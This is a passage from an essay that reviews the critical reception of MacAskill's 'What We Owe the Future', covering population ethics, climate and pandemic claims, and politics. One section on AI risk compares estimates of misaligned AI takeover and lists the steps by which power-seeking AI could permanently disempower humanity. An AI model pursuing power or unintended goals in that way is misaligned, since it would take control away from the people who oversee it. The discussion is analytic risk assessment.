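So the migraine argument does not refute neutrality in Setiya's form, but that form has the awkward implication that adding a supposedly neutral life can make up for a real harm to someone who already exists. Suppose that adding a person at level 50 is neutral. Adding that person at level 60 instead, while taking 5 points from someone who already exists, is better than the first addition, because it involves the same people and the gain is twice the loss. It therefore can't be worse than adding nobody, or the first addition would be worse too. The result is no worse even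 though someone already alive has lost out and the only other change was supposed to be neutral.

The philosopher Richard Chappell raises other objections to neutrality in *Puzzles for everyone*, a direct reply to Setiya. If happy lives add nothing, he argues, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for people now alive could make up for the absence of all future generations. He asks readers who find the party appealing to imagine Cleopatra making the same choice. Chappell also argues that neutrality doesn't fully escape the Repugnant Conclusion, because it treats a utopia and a vast population with barely good lives as merely on a par. He adds that nobody is neutral about extra good years within a single life, although the same puzzle about quantity and quality arises there.

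A commenter answered that people who hold the neutral view can still want humanity to continue, since much of what they do now in science, art or politics would otherwise lose its meaning. This makes the party example somewhat less troubling, at least for a generation that cares about such things. Setiya's human story also gives him a reason to prefer utopia to the rock. But if he relies on it, he accepts that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular, so he can no longer reject MacAskill's view merely because it implies the same.

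### Alexander keeps World A

Alexander objects mainly to the conclusions that follow from the total view. He compares arguing with moral philosophers to a mugging in which you make a few harmless admissions and end up losing your wallet. His example uses a scale from −100 to 100, where someone at 0 does not care whether they live or die.

| World | People | Happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion |
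| B | 5 billion and 5 billion | 100 and 80 | 900 billion |
| C | 10 billion | 95 | 950 billion |
| Next round | 20 billion | 90 | 1,800 billion |
| Round after | 40 billion | 85 | 3,400 billion |

World B adds five billion happy people, perhaps on another planet, without making anyone worse off. In World C, each of the original people loses 5 points and each newcomer gains 15, so the world is both fairer and happier on average. Repeating the two moves raises the total each time while everyone's life gets a little worse. Alexander ends at a trillion people with happiness 0.01. This is a slip, because their total is 10 billion, a fiftieth of World A's, so the total view would not favour that world. The argument is easy to repair, since fifty trillion people at 0.01 would equal World A's total and any larger number would exceed it.

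MacAskill replies in the book that such lives might not be so bad. He argues that people avoid suicide out of stubbornness or moral conviction, so a life just worth living need not resemble the life of someone close to suicide. Alexander is not persuaded. "Just don't create new people!" he writes, proposing to stay in World A even though the first step away from it looks like an obvious improvement.

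Refusing that step is an odd precaution, since nobody who moves to World B is forced to carry on. The refusal makes more sense as a judgement about evidence. Alexander doubts each step more than he doubts that the last world is worse than the first, so he concludes that some step must be wrong. This is a respectable way to reason, and MacAskill does much the same when he rejects neutrality because of what it implies about migraines. But Alexander still needs a rule to identify which step is wrong.

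Alexander's rule is that creating a life below zero is always bad, and that creating a positive life below the average is neutral to slightly bad. The people added in World B have a happiness of 80 while everyone else is at 100, so adding them is no improvement. He admits the rule implies that very poor people do something slightly wrong by having children, but he dismisses the concern because he thinks the parents' joy outweighs it.

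Alexander's rule creates worse problems elsewhere. It makes the value of a birth depend on how happy everyone else is. A child at 80 is a good addition to a world that averages 70, but a slightly bad one if astronomers discover a large, very happy civilisation that lifts the average to 90. Slightly bad additions also add up. If each happy but below-average life counts as −1 and a life of torture as −1,000, creating 1,001 happy people is worse than creating one person to be tortured. Alexander reports MacAskill's proof of a similar result against anyone who sets a minimum quality for good additions, but doesn't apply it to his own rule. He could call below-average lives neutral instead of slightly bad, but then he would hold Setiya's position on all of them and inherit its problems. His last resort is to refuse to extend any principle to infinity. That protects him from the mugging, but leaves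 him with nothing to say about large populations, which are the book's subject.

### How much survives if neutrality is true

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for an academic journal, the Oxford philosopher Michael Plant (2023) complains that MacAskill dismisses neutrality too quickly. MacAskill calls the premise "future people count" simple and presents it as a point about distance in time. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while nearly all people of the far future are hypothetical, and their existence depends on our choices. He thinks the honest premise would be "hypothetical people count", which many readers would question. He adds that MacAskill defends the total view in about four pages, and that philosophers don't sign a statement that something isn't a decisive objection unless many of their colleagues think it is.

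(Strictly, MacAskill's uncertainty between theories leads him to set a "low but positive" level of well-being above which new lives add value. Plant rightly treats this as almost the same as the total view.)

A longtermist replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that neutrality is a fringe position and that Plant had named only two defenders. Plant answered with a longer list and said that, in his experience, a large minority of philosophers at seminars lean towards neutrality. Work on the view continues. Bykvist (2024) reviews *The Existence Puzzles*, a book in which the philosopher M. A. Roberts builds a theory of population ethics around Narveson's slogan.

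The forum reply makes a better point when it notes that MacAskill's argument does not depend entirely on rejecting neutrality. He writes that anyone who accepts neutrality might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. They would still want to protect people alive today from a catastrophe, and might regret the lost art and science, but would not count the absence of later generations as a loss in itself. This also partly answers Setiya. Plant responded that he had only said neutrality would weaken the case, and that longtermists' favourite cause is preventing extinction so that many happy generations can exist.

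Making the future good also raises a problem, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and so who is born. Plant imagines a policy that leads to Bob's existence instead of Angela's. It isn't better for Angela, who never lives, and arguably not for Bob, who would otherwise not have existed to be worse off. So the premise that we can make future people's lives go better looks false. According to the forum reply, this reasoning implies that burying millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years would be harmless, provided the policy also changed who was born, a conclusion few people will accept. Wolfendale offers a solution that keeps neutrality. We can owe something to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be, just as a school can owe next year's pupils a safe building before anyone knows their names.

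With that repair, neutrality removes the case for reducing extinction risk from Setiya's example but leaves the case for preventing value lock-in as large as before. Suppose his 8 trillion people will exist whatever we do, and a permanent lock-in of bad values would lower each life by 20 points on Alexander's scale. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is then worth 160 million points. Saving a million people today, each with a whole life at 100 points ahead of them, is worth at most 100 million. Setiya's conclusion that the truth is "much closer to common sense" therefore also depends on the premise that nobody can foreseeably change values for so long.

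Plant argues for that premise. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which he thinks is a generous assumption, their effect covers 0.03 per cent of the million years in the book's subtitle. The forum reply is that people now have the means to destroy themselves, which no earlier generation had. That is a good answer about extinction, but it does little to show that anyone can steer values, which is the claim a neutralist needs supported.

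Neutrality also fits badly with the common belief that miserable lives are bad to create. If 1 per cent of 8 trillion future lives were miserable, 80 billion lives would count against the future and the happy ones would not count in its favour, so extinction might seem better than survival. The value Setiya sees in the human story could outweigh this harm, but he would have to explain how it can do so when only the harm grows with the number of lives.

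### Whether longtermism changes what to do

Alexander's other objection would stand even if MacAskill were right about population ethics. He argues that the disasters longtermists fear threaten people now alive, so nobody needs to care about the year 30,000 to want to prevent them. He cites a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who then put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. His argument does not depend on those dates, and earlier ones would make it stronger. He makes the same argument about pandemics and nuclear war. Plant agrees that the book's priorities are things "we already have reason to care about", and notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the book's publication and his review, had made advanced AI an immediate concern.

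Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the book, answered that the two outlooks sometimes diverge, and that only longtermism gives a robust reason to prioritize existential-risk charities. Alexander was not sure. Lifland's own near-term analysis still ranked AI risk as the most cost-effective cause, with only animal welfare close. But Alexander recognized that MacAskill has to side with Lifland, or the book would have had little point, and he complained that the book never made clear which questions the two outlooks answer differently.

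On Setiya's figures, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 8,000 lives to someone who counts only people now alive, and about 8 million to someone who counts everyone. If the same money would save 5,000 people from malaria, both should fund the cut in risk. If it would save 20,000, the first should fund malaria prevention and the second should still fund the cut in risk. So Alexander is right that the two views agree when the alternative would save fewer than 8,000 people, and Lifland is right that they differ across the very wide range from there to about 8 million. Since nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk, donors will often not know which case they face.

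Some projects clearly support Lifland's position. A refuge that would keep a few thousand people alive through a plague that killed everyone else would do almost nothing for the 8 billion people alive today, but on the total view it could be the most valuable thing money can buy. MacAskill's additional reason for leaving fossil fuels in the ground is a less extreme example.

The book gives no guidance on how far to go in this direction. Plant points out that MacAskill's three premises do not by themselves make the future a key priority. The same premises hold for philosophers, who count, could be numerous, and could have their lives improved, yet nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. To show that the long-term future is one, MacAskill would have had to compare it with a rival priority such as global poverty, and Plant found no such comparison in the book.

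## Other reviews: readability, factual accuracy, AI risk and politics

Most other reviewers spent less time on population ethics. They largely agreed that MacAskill writes well, but disagreed about whether he had his facts right, how much he should worry about AI, and whose politics the book served.

### The case for the book

Oliver Burkeman, who writes about time and anxiety, called *What We Owe the Future* a "thrilling book" in the Guardian and liked its hopefulness. He thought it offered readers a life with less guilt over every choice of groceries or transport and more real effect on other people. He wrote that readers who took their own enjoyment of life seriously would want billions more people to enjoy life too.

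The highest praise came from Richard Chappell, the philosopher who also defended MacAskill against Setiya. In *Review of What We Owe the Future*, Chappell (2022) wrote that the book did for longtermism what *Animal Liberation* had done for the case against speciesism, because both ask a general audience to widen the circle of beings whose interests count. MacAskill had hoped for exactly this in his pre-order post, and Chappell is not an independent reviewer, since the two have collaborated. The comparison is also weaker on practical advice, because Singer's readers knew what to stop eating, whereas Kelsey Piper, a journalist who shares most of MacAskill's outlook, called his advice "disappointingly scant" in the magazine *Asterisk*.

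Praise from the book's critics is better evidence that it is readable. Plant, who rejected much of the argument, found the book "joyful, even moving, to read", and Bykvist called its analogies captivating.

Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, liked the book's politics. In Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he points out that MacAskill's fear of value lock-in leads him to defend free speech, "fairly free migration" and charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. MacAskill also rejects an end to growth, comparing civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stops before the top. Bailey adds that the great gains of the past two centuries, such as the rise in life expectancy from under 30 to 73, came only after free markets, secure property and the rule of law. He admits that MacAskill does not directly address what caused these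 gains, so this argument for liberalism is Bailey's own. Other passages suit a libertarian less well, such as one Crary quotes in which MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business.

### Fifteen degrees of warming

Piper described the book as "almost fanatically cited and fact-checked", but a few sentences on climate change drew more complaints about accuracy than anything else in it. There MacAskill considers an unlikely worst case in which humanity burns all recoverable fossil fuel. According to The New Republic, his figures are three trillion tons of carbon and 7 to 9.5 degrees of warming. He writes that this would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, a "colossal injustice" because they have contributed least to the problem. But he finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, since richer countries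 could adapt and frozen land would thaw. He admits that most research stops below five degrees, but his best guess is that farming would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, because "the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions."

Setiya was uneasy about the chapter, and Crary called the guess "chillingly casual". The New Republic objected that MacAskill never considers whether mass starvation would cause wars, and relies instead on conflict researchers who rate climate as a minor cause. Those researchers studied a world that has warmed by little more than one degree, so their findings are a poor guide to the effects of ten degrees of warming.

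The most specific objection came from a reader who looked up the source for the sentence about crops and commented under Torres's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Lethal limits are about 45 to 47 degrees Celsius, but maize and rice lose nearly their whole yield if temperatures reach roughly 30 to 34 degrees when they flower. MacAskill therefore supported his guess with the wrong measurement, because plants can survive heat that leaves them with almost no grain. This does not prove that agriculture would end, since farmers might still plant in cooler months or nearer the poles.

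Torres also argued that longtermists paint a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. Another reader replied that the sources Torres cited for this predict millions of people in poverty, ruined ecosystems and political instability. Those sources deny only that climate change is likely to cause extinction, and it is a mistake to treat that as complacency.

In a separate complaint, Torres claimed that MacAskill's team had never consulted five of the researchers thanked in the acknowledgements, and the *Bulletin* repeated the claim on Twitter. A member of the team replied under the article that they had asked 106 experts for feedback and had contacted four of the five, as they had told the *Bulletin* before publication. One had been too busy to advise, and the team had thanked that person by mistake. This rebuts the claim as Torres made it, though the experts who were contacted did not necessarily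 give advice.

One of the consulted scientists also replied to Torres on Twitter. The scientist had known that the request was to review a chapter of MacAskill's book, had checked the section on likely emissions, and thought MacAskill had represented the field well. The scientist also thought Torres had quoted the crop sentence out of context. COVID killed millions without coming close to destroying civilisation, and pointing this out does not make light of COVID. But the scientist said that the research on crops was outside their expertise. Each adviser checked only part of the book, so the list of 106 names does not show that a crop scientist approved the sentence about crops.

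Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, objects that a world war would bring on several of the book's disasters at once. MacAskill presents a breakdown of international cooperation and prolonged stagnation as two separate ways for decarbonisation to get stuck, and puts the risk of each at about one in three. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both would be one in nine and the chance of at least one would be five in nine. If they always came together, both of those chances would be one in three. Correlation therefore makes the worst combinations more likely, which matter most in a chapter about collapse, but it doesn't make every figure in the book too optimistic, as Schliesser suggests it does.

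### Foresight about pandemics

Joshua Stein of Georgetown University, who has postgraduate training in public health, checked the book's account of pandemic preparedness. MacAskill writes that he raised the possibility of a global pandemic in 2017. He also writes that Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant in the area in 2015 and has since given more than $100 million, was one of the few funders of pandemic preparedness before COVID. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, replies that specialists had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s. President Bush announced $7 billion for preparedness in 2005. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, started in 2017 with $460 million, and its founders had drawn up the plan by 2015.

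Stein overstates his case in places. By his own dates, longtermists were two decades behind the experts, not the three he claims. He also compares Open Philanthropy's grants with the whole budget of the World Health Organization, most of which has nothing to do with pandemics. And $100 million from one foundation is not trivial beside $460 million from a coalition of governments and charities. His main point still holds, because MacAskill offers the early warning as a reason to trust longtermists' judgement. By 2015 specialists and presidents already knew of the warning, so repeating it showed good sense about whom to listen to, not unusual foresight. Stein reports that experts on climate and nuclear weapons found similar faults in their own areas, but he gives no examples. He still recommends the book for its power to motivate readers.

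### AI risk and stagnation

Eli Lifland agrees with MacAskill that future people matter but argues that the book would direct its readers to the wrong problems. He mainly criticizes endnote 2.22, where MacAskill gives most of his own probabilities for this century.

| Estimate | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI this century | 3% | 35% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% | 80% |
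| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Expected length of stagnation | over 1,000 years | about 600 years |

Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Lifland reconstructed the 33 per cent by adding the 3 per cent for takeover to MacAskill's 30 per cent for faster-than-exponential growth, which Lifland assumed would come almost entirely from AI.

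Lifland reached his own 35 per cent by multiplying six probabilities, following a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

- it becomes feasible by 2100 to build AI that can plan and outperform people at gaining power (80%);
- people have strong incentives to build it (85%);
- safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe (75%);
- some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (90%);
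- they permanently disempower humanity (80%);
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Lifland first published an estimate of 40 per cent because of a multiplication error. The result is also very sensitive to its inputs, and lowering each by ten percentage points reduces it to 16 per cent. Carlsmith first estimated 5 per cent by 2070 and later raised this to above 10. Lifland said that further thought could move his estimate anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, but even 10 per cent is more than three times MacAskill's figure.

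On stagnation, MacAskill argues that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has not sped up, so each advance takes far more work than it used to. Lifland accepts much of this but doubts that economic statistics capture the internet's value to researchers. He also expects that some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement before it accepted a permanent halt to technological progress. A halt of many centuries would require the whole world to adopt and keep one anti-technological culture, which he thinks very unlikely.

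Most of the gap between their stagnation estimates, however, comes from their AI forecasts. Lifland's 80 per cent for transformative AI leaves at most 20 per cent for stagnation, and he gives it a quarter of that, or 5 per cent. MacAskill's AI forecast leaves 67 per cent, and he gives stagnation about half of that. If he kept that half but accepted Lifland's AI forecast, his 35 per cent would fall to about 10. The difference affects what to do. MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it could prevent stagnation, while Lifland thinks it would be bad.

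Piper identified another disagreement behind the 3 per cent figure. MacAskill thinks people will probably manage to give AI the goals they choose, but may choose narrow, present-day ones, so he considers it urgent to improve values now. Piper and most others who work on AI safety think people are more likely to fail to control AI's goals at all. Better human values would then be little help, since the AI's goals would not reflect them.

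MacAskill thanked Lifland for "constructive critical engagement" but said he was too busy to reply in full. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. MacAskill later commented on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, putting the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on exactly how the term is defined. His earlier estimate of 3 per cent falls within this range, so he had not clearly revised it.

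His view of the pace of progress is harder to reconcile with the book. He wrote that he expected "massive acceleration" and considered it the key challenge. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one. He gave no new figure for stagnation, but the endnote had called it the most likely course for the century. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose "AI 2027" scenario Lifland co-wrote, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Everyone who wrote the update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's criticism of the stagnation estimate has therefore held up well. Neither his 35 per cent estimate for takeover nor MacAskill's 3 per cent has been tested.

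MacAskill has since put more weight on another claim in the same endnote, that civilisation's survival is worth less than 1 per cent of the best future people could achieve. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which he cites for his current view, gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a future worth 10 per cent of the best possible one if it survives. The expected value is 8 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain 36 times as large. The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out how easily anyone could solve either problem, which was Piper's objection to the book's hopes of changing values.

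His practical advice has changed more. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urges the movement to take on "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above human level. That includes the welfare and character of AI systems and the danger that a few people use them to seize power. He still fears value lock-in, but his programme now centres on AI.

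### Critics on the left and right

Two reviews attack the phrase "the point of view of the universe", which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used for a moral standpoint that favours nobody. One is Crary's, in the left-wing journal Radical Philosophy, and the other is *Ethics for Inhumans*, in Mises Wire, which comes from an institute that promotes free-market economics. Both reviewers think that nobody can reason well about ethics from that standpoint, but they disagree about what is lost.

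Crary argues that an observer who only adds up well-being can record that a group is badly off, but cannot understand the injustice without knowing the history of the institutions that produced it. She sees the result in MacAskill's remedies for climate change, such as clean energy and international agreements to cut emissions, which leave the economic system alone. Schliesser makes a similar point about the "colossal injustice" that MacAskill mentions in the climate passage and then drops. But impartiality does not require ignorance of history, and many abolitionists argued from the Golden Rule, which is itself an impartial principle.

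The Mises Wire review objects that concern for future people would override duties to family and friends. MacAskill writes that special relationships matter and claims only that "future people matter significantly". The reviewer replies that there could be enough future people to outweigh any such concession. The book supposes that they could outnumber the living by ten thousand to one, so even if each counted for a ten-thousandth as much, together they would count equally. This argument works only if a parent's duty to a child is one more value to add to the total. Many philosophers instead treat that duty as a limit on what people can be required to do to increase the total, and MacAskill's limited claim is compatible with that view.

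The two sides also distrust the people who would do the planning. The Wall Street Journal ran Barton Swaim's review under the headline "A Technocrat's Dream", and City Journal quotes a Washington Post reviewer who thought the book let technology and finance elites indulge "their anti-humanistic tendencies". Crary objects that rich donors decide which dangers deserve money, with tax relief and little public control, and that longtermism is flattering to them because it leaves the source of their wealth unexamined. She wants social movements to take over the work. Mises Wire argues that people should be left to their own attachments. It finds MacAskill's policies "rather banal", and The New Republic calls his advice on values platitudes.

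The reviews disagree more sharply about economic growth. The New Republic attacks the commitment to growth that Reason admires, citing a geologist's estimate that replacing fossil fuels would require 940 million tons of nickel, which would take 400 years to mine at present capacity. The calculation assumes that capacity never grows, but the reviewer is right that MacAskill pays little attention to physical limits.

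The book's history of abolition raises the question of who changes the world. *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses Eric Williams, the historian who linked abolition to slavery's declining profits, and then cites Robin Blackburn against him, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. The objection is weaker than it looks. Williams argued both that slavery helped finance British industry and that its decline helped end it. Blackburn's book stops in 1800, before Britain abolished the slave trade, so it bears mainly on the first claim, while MacAskill disputes the second. (The essay makes much of Williams's title but gets it wrong. It is *Capitalism and Slavery*.)

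The New Republic essay is more persuasive about Benjamin Lay, the eighteenth-century Quaker MacAskill holds up as a model. MacAskill's source for Lay's life presents Lay's attack on slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace, which MacAskill leaves out. The essay imagines Lay's fury at being told to tone down his protests and seek a think tank internship. MacAskill tells readers to "aspire to be weirdos like him", but his closing chapter recommends voting, donating and choosing a career carefully, and warns against alienating loved ones by promoting ideas too aggressively.

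MacAskill's general answer to the charge of neglecting the living is that many measures help both present and future people. Clean energy, for example, reduces deaths from air pollution now and the risk of extreme warming later. This is a good reply to Mises Wire, since people can support such measures without abandoning their families, but a weaker one to Crary. Schliesser acknowledges that the book repeatedly warns against sacrificing present people, but he distinguishes not harming them from repairing harm already done to them. Compensating countries that climate change has already damaged would do little for people in the year 3000, so anyone looking for measures that help both groups would tend to overlook it.
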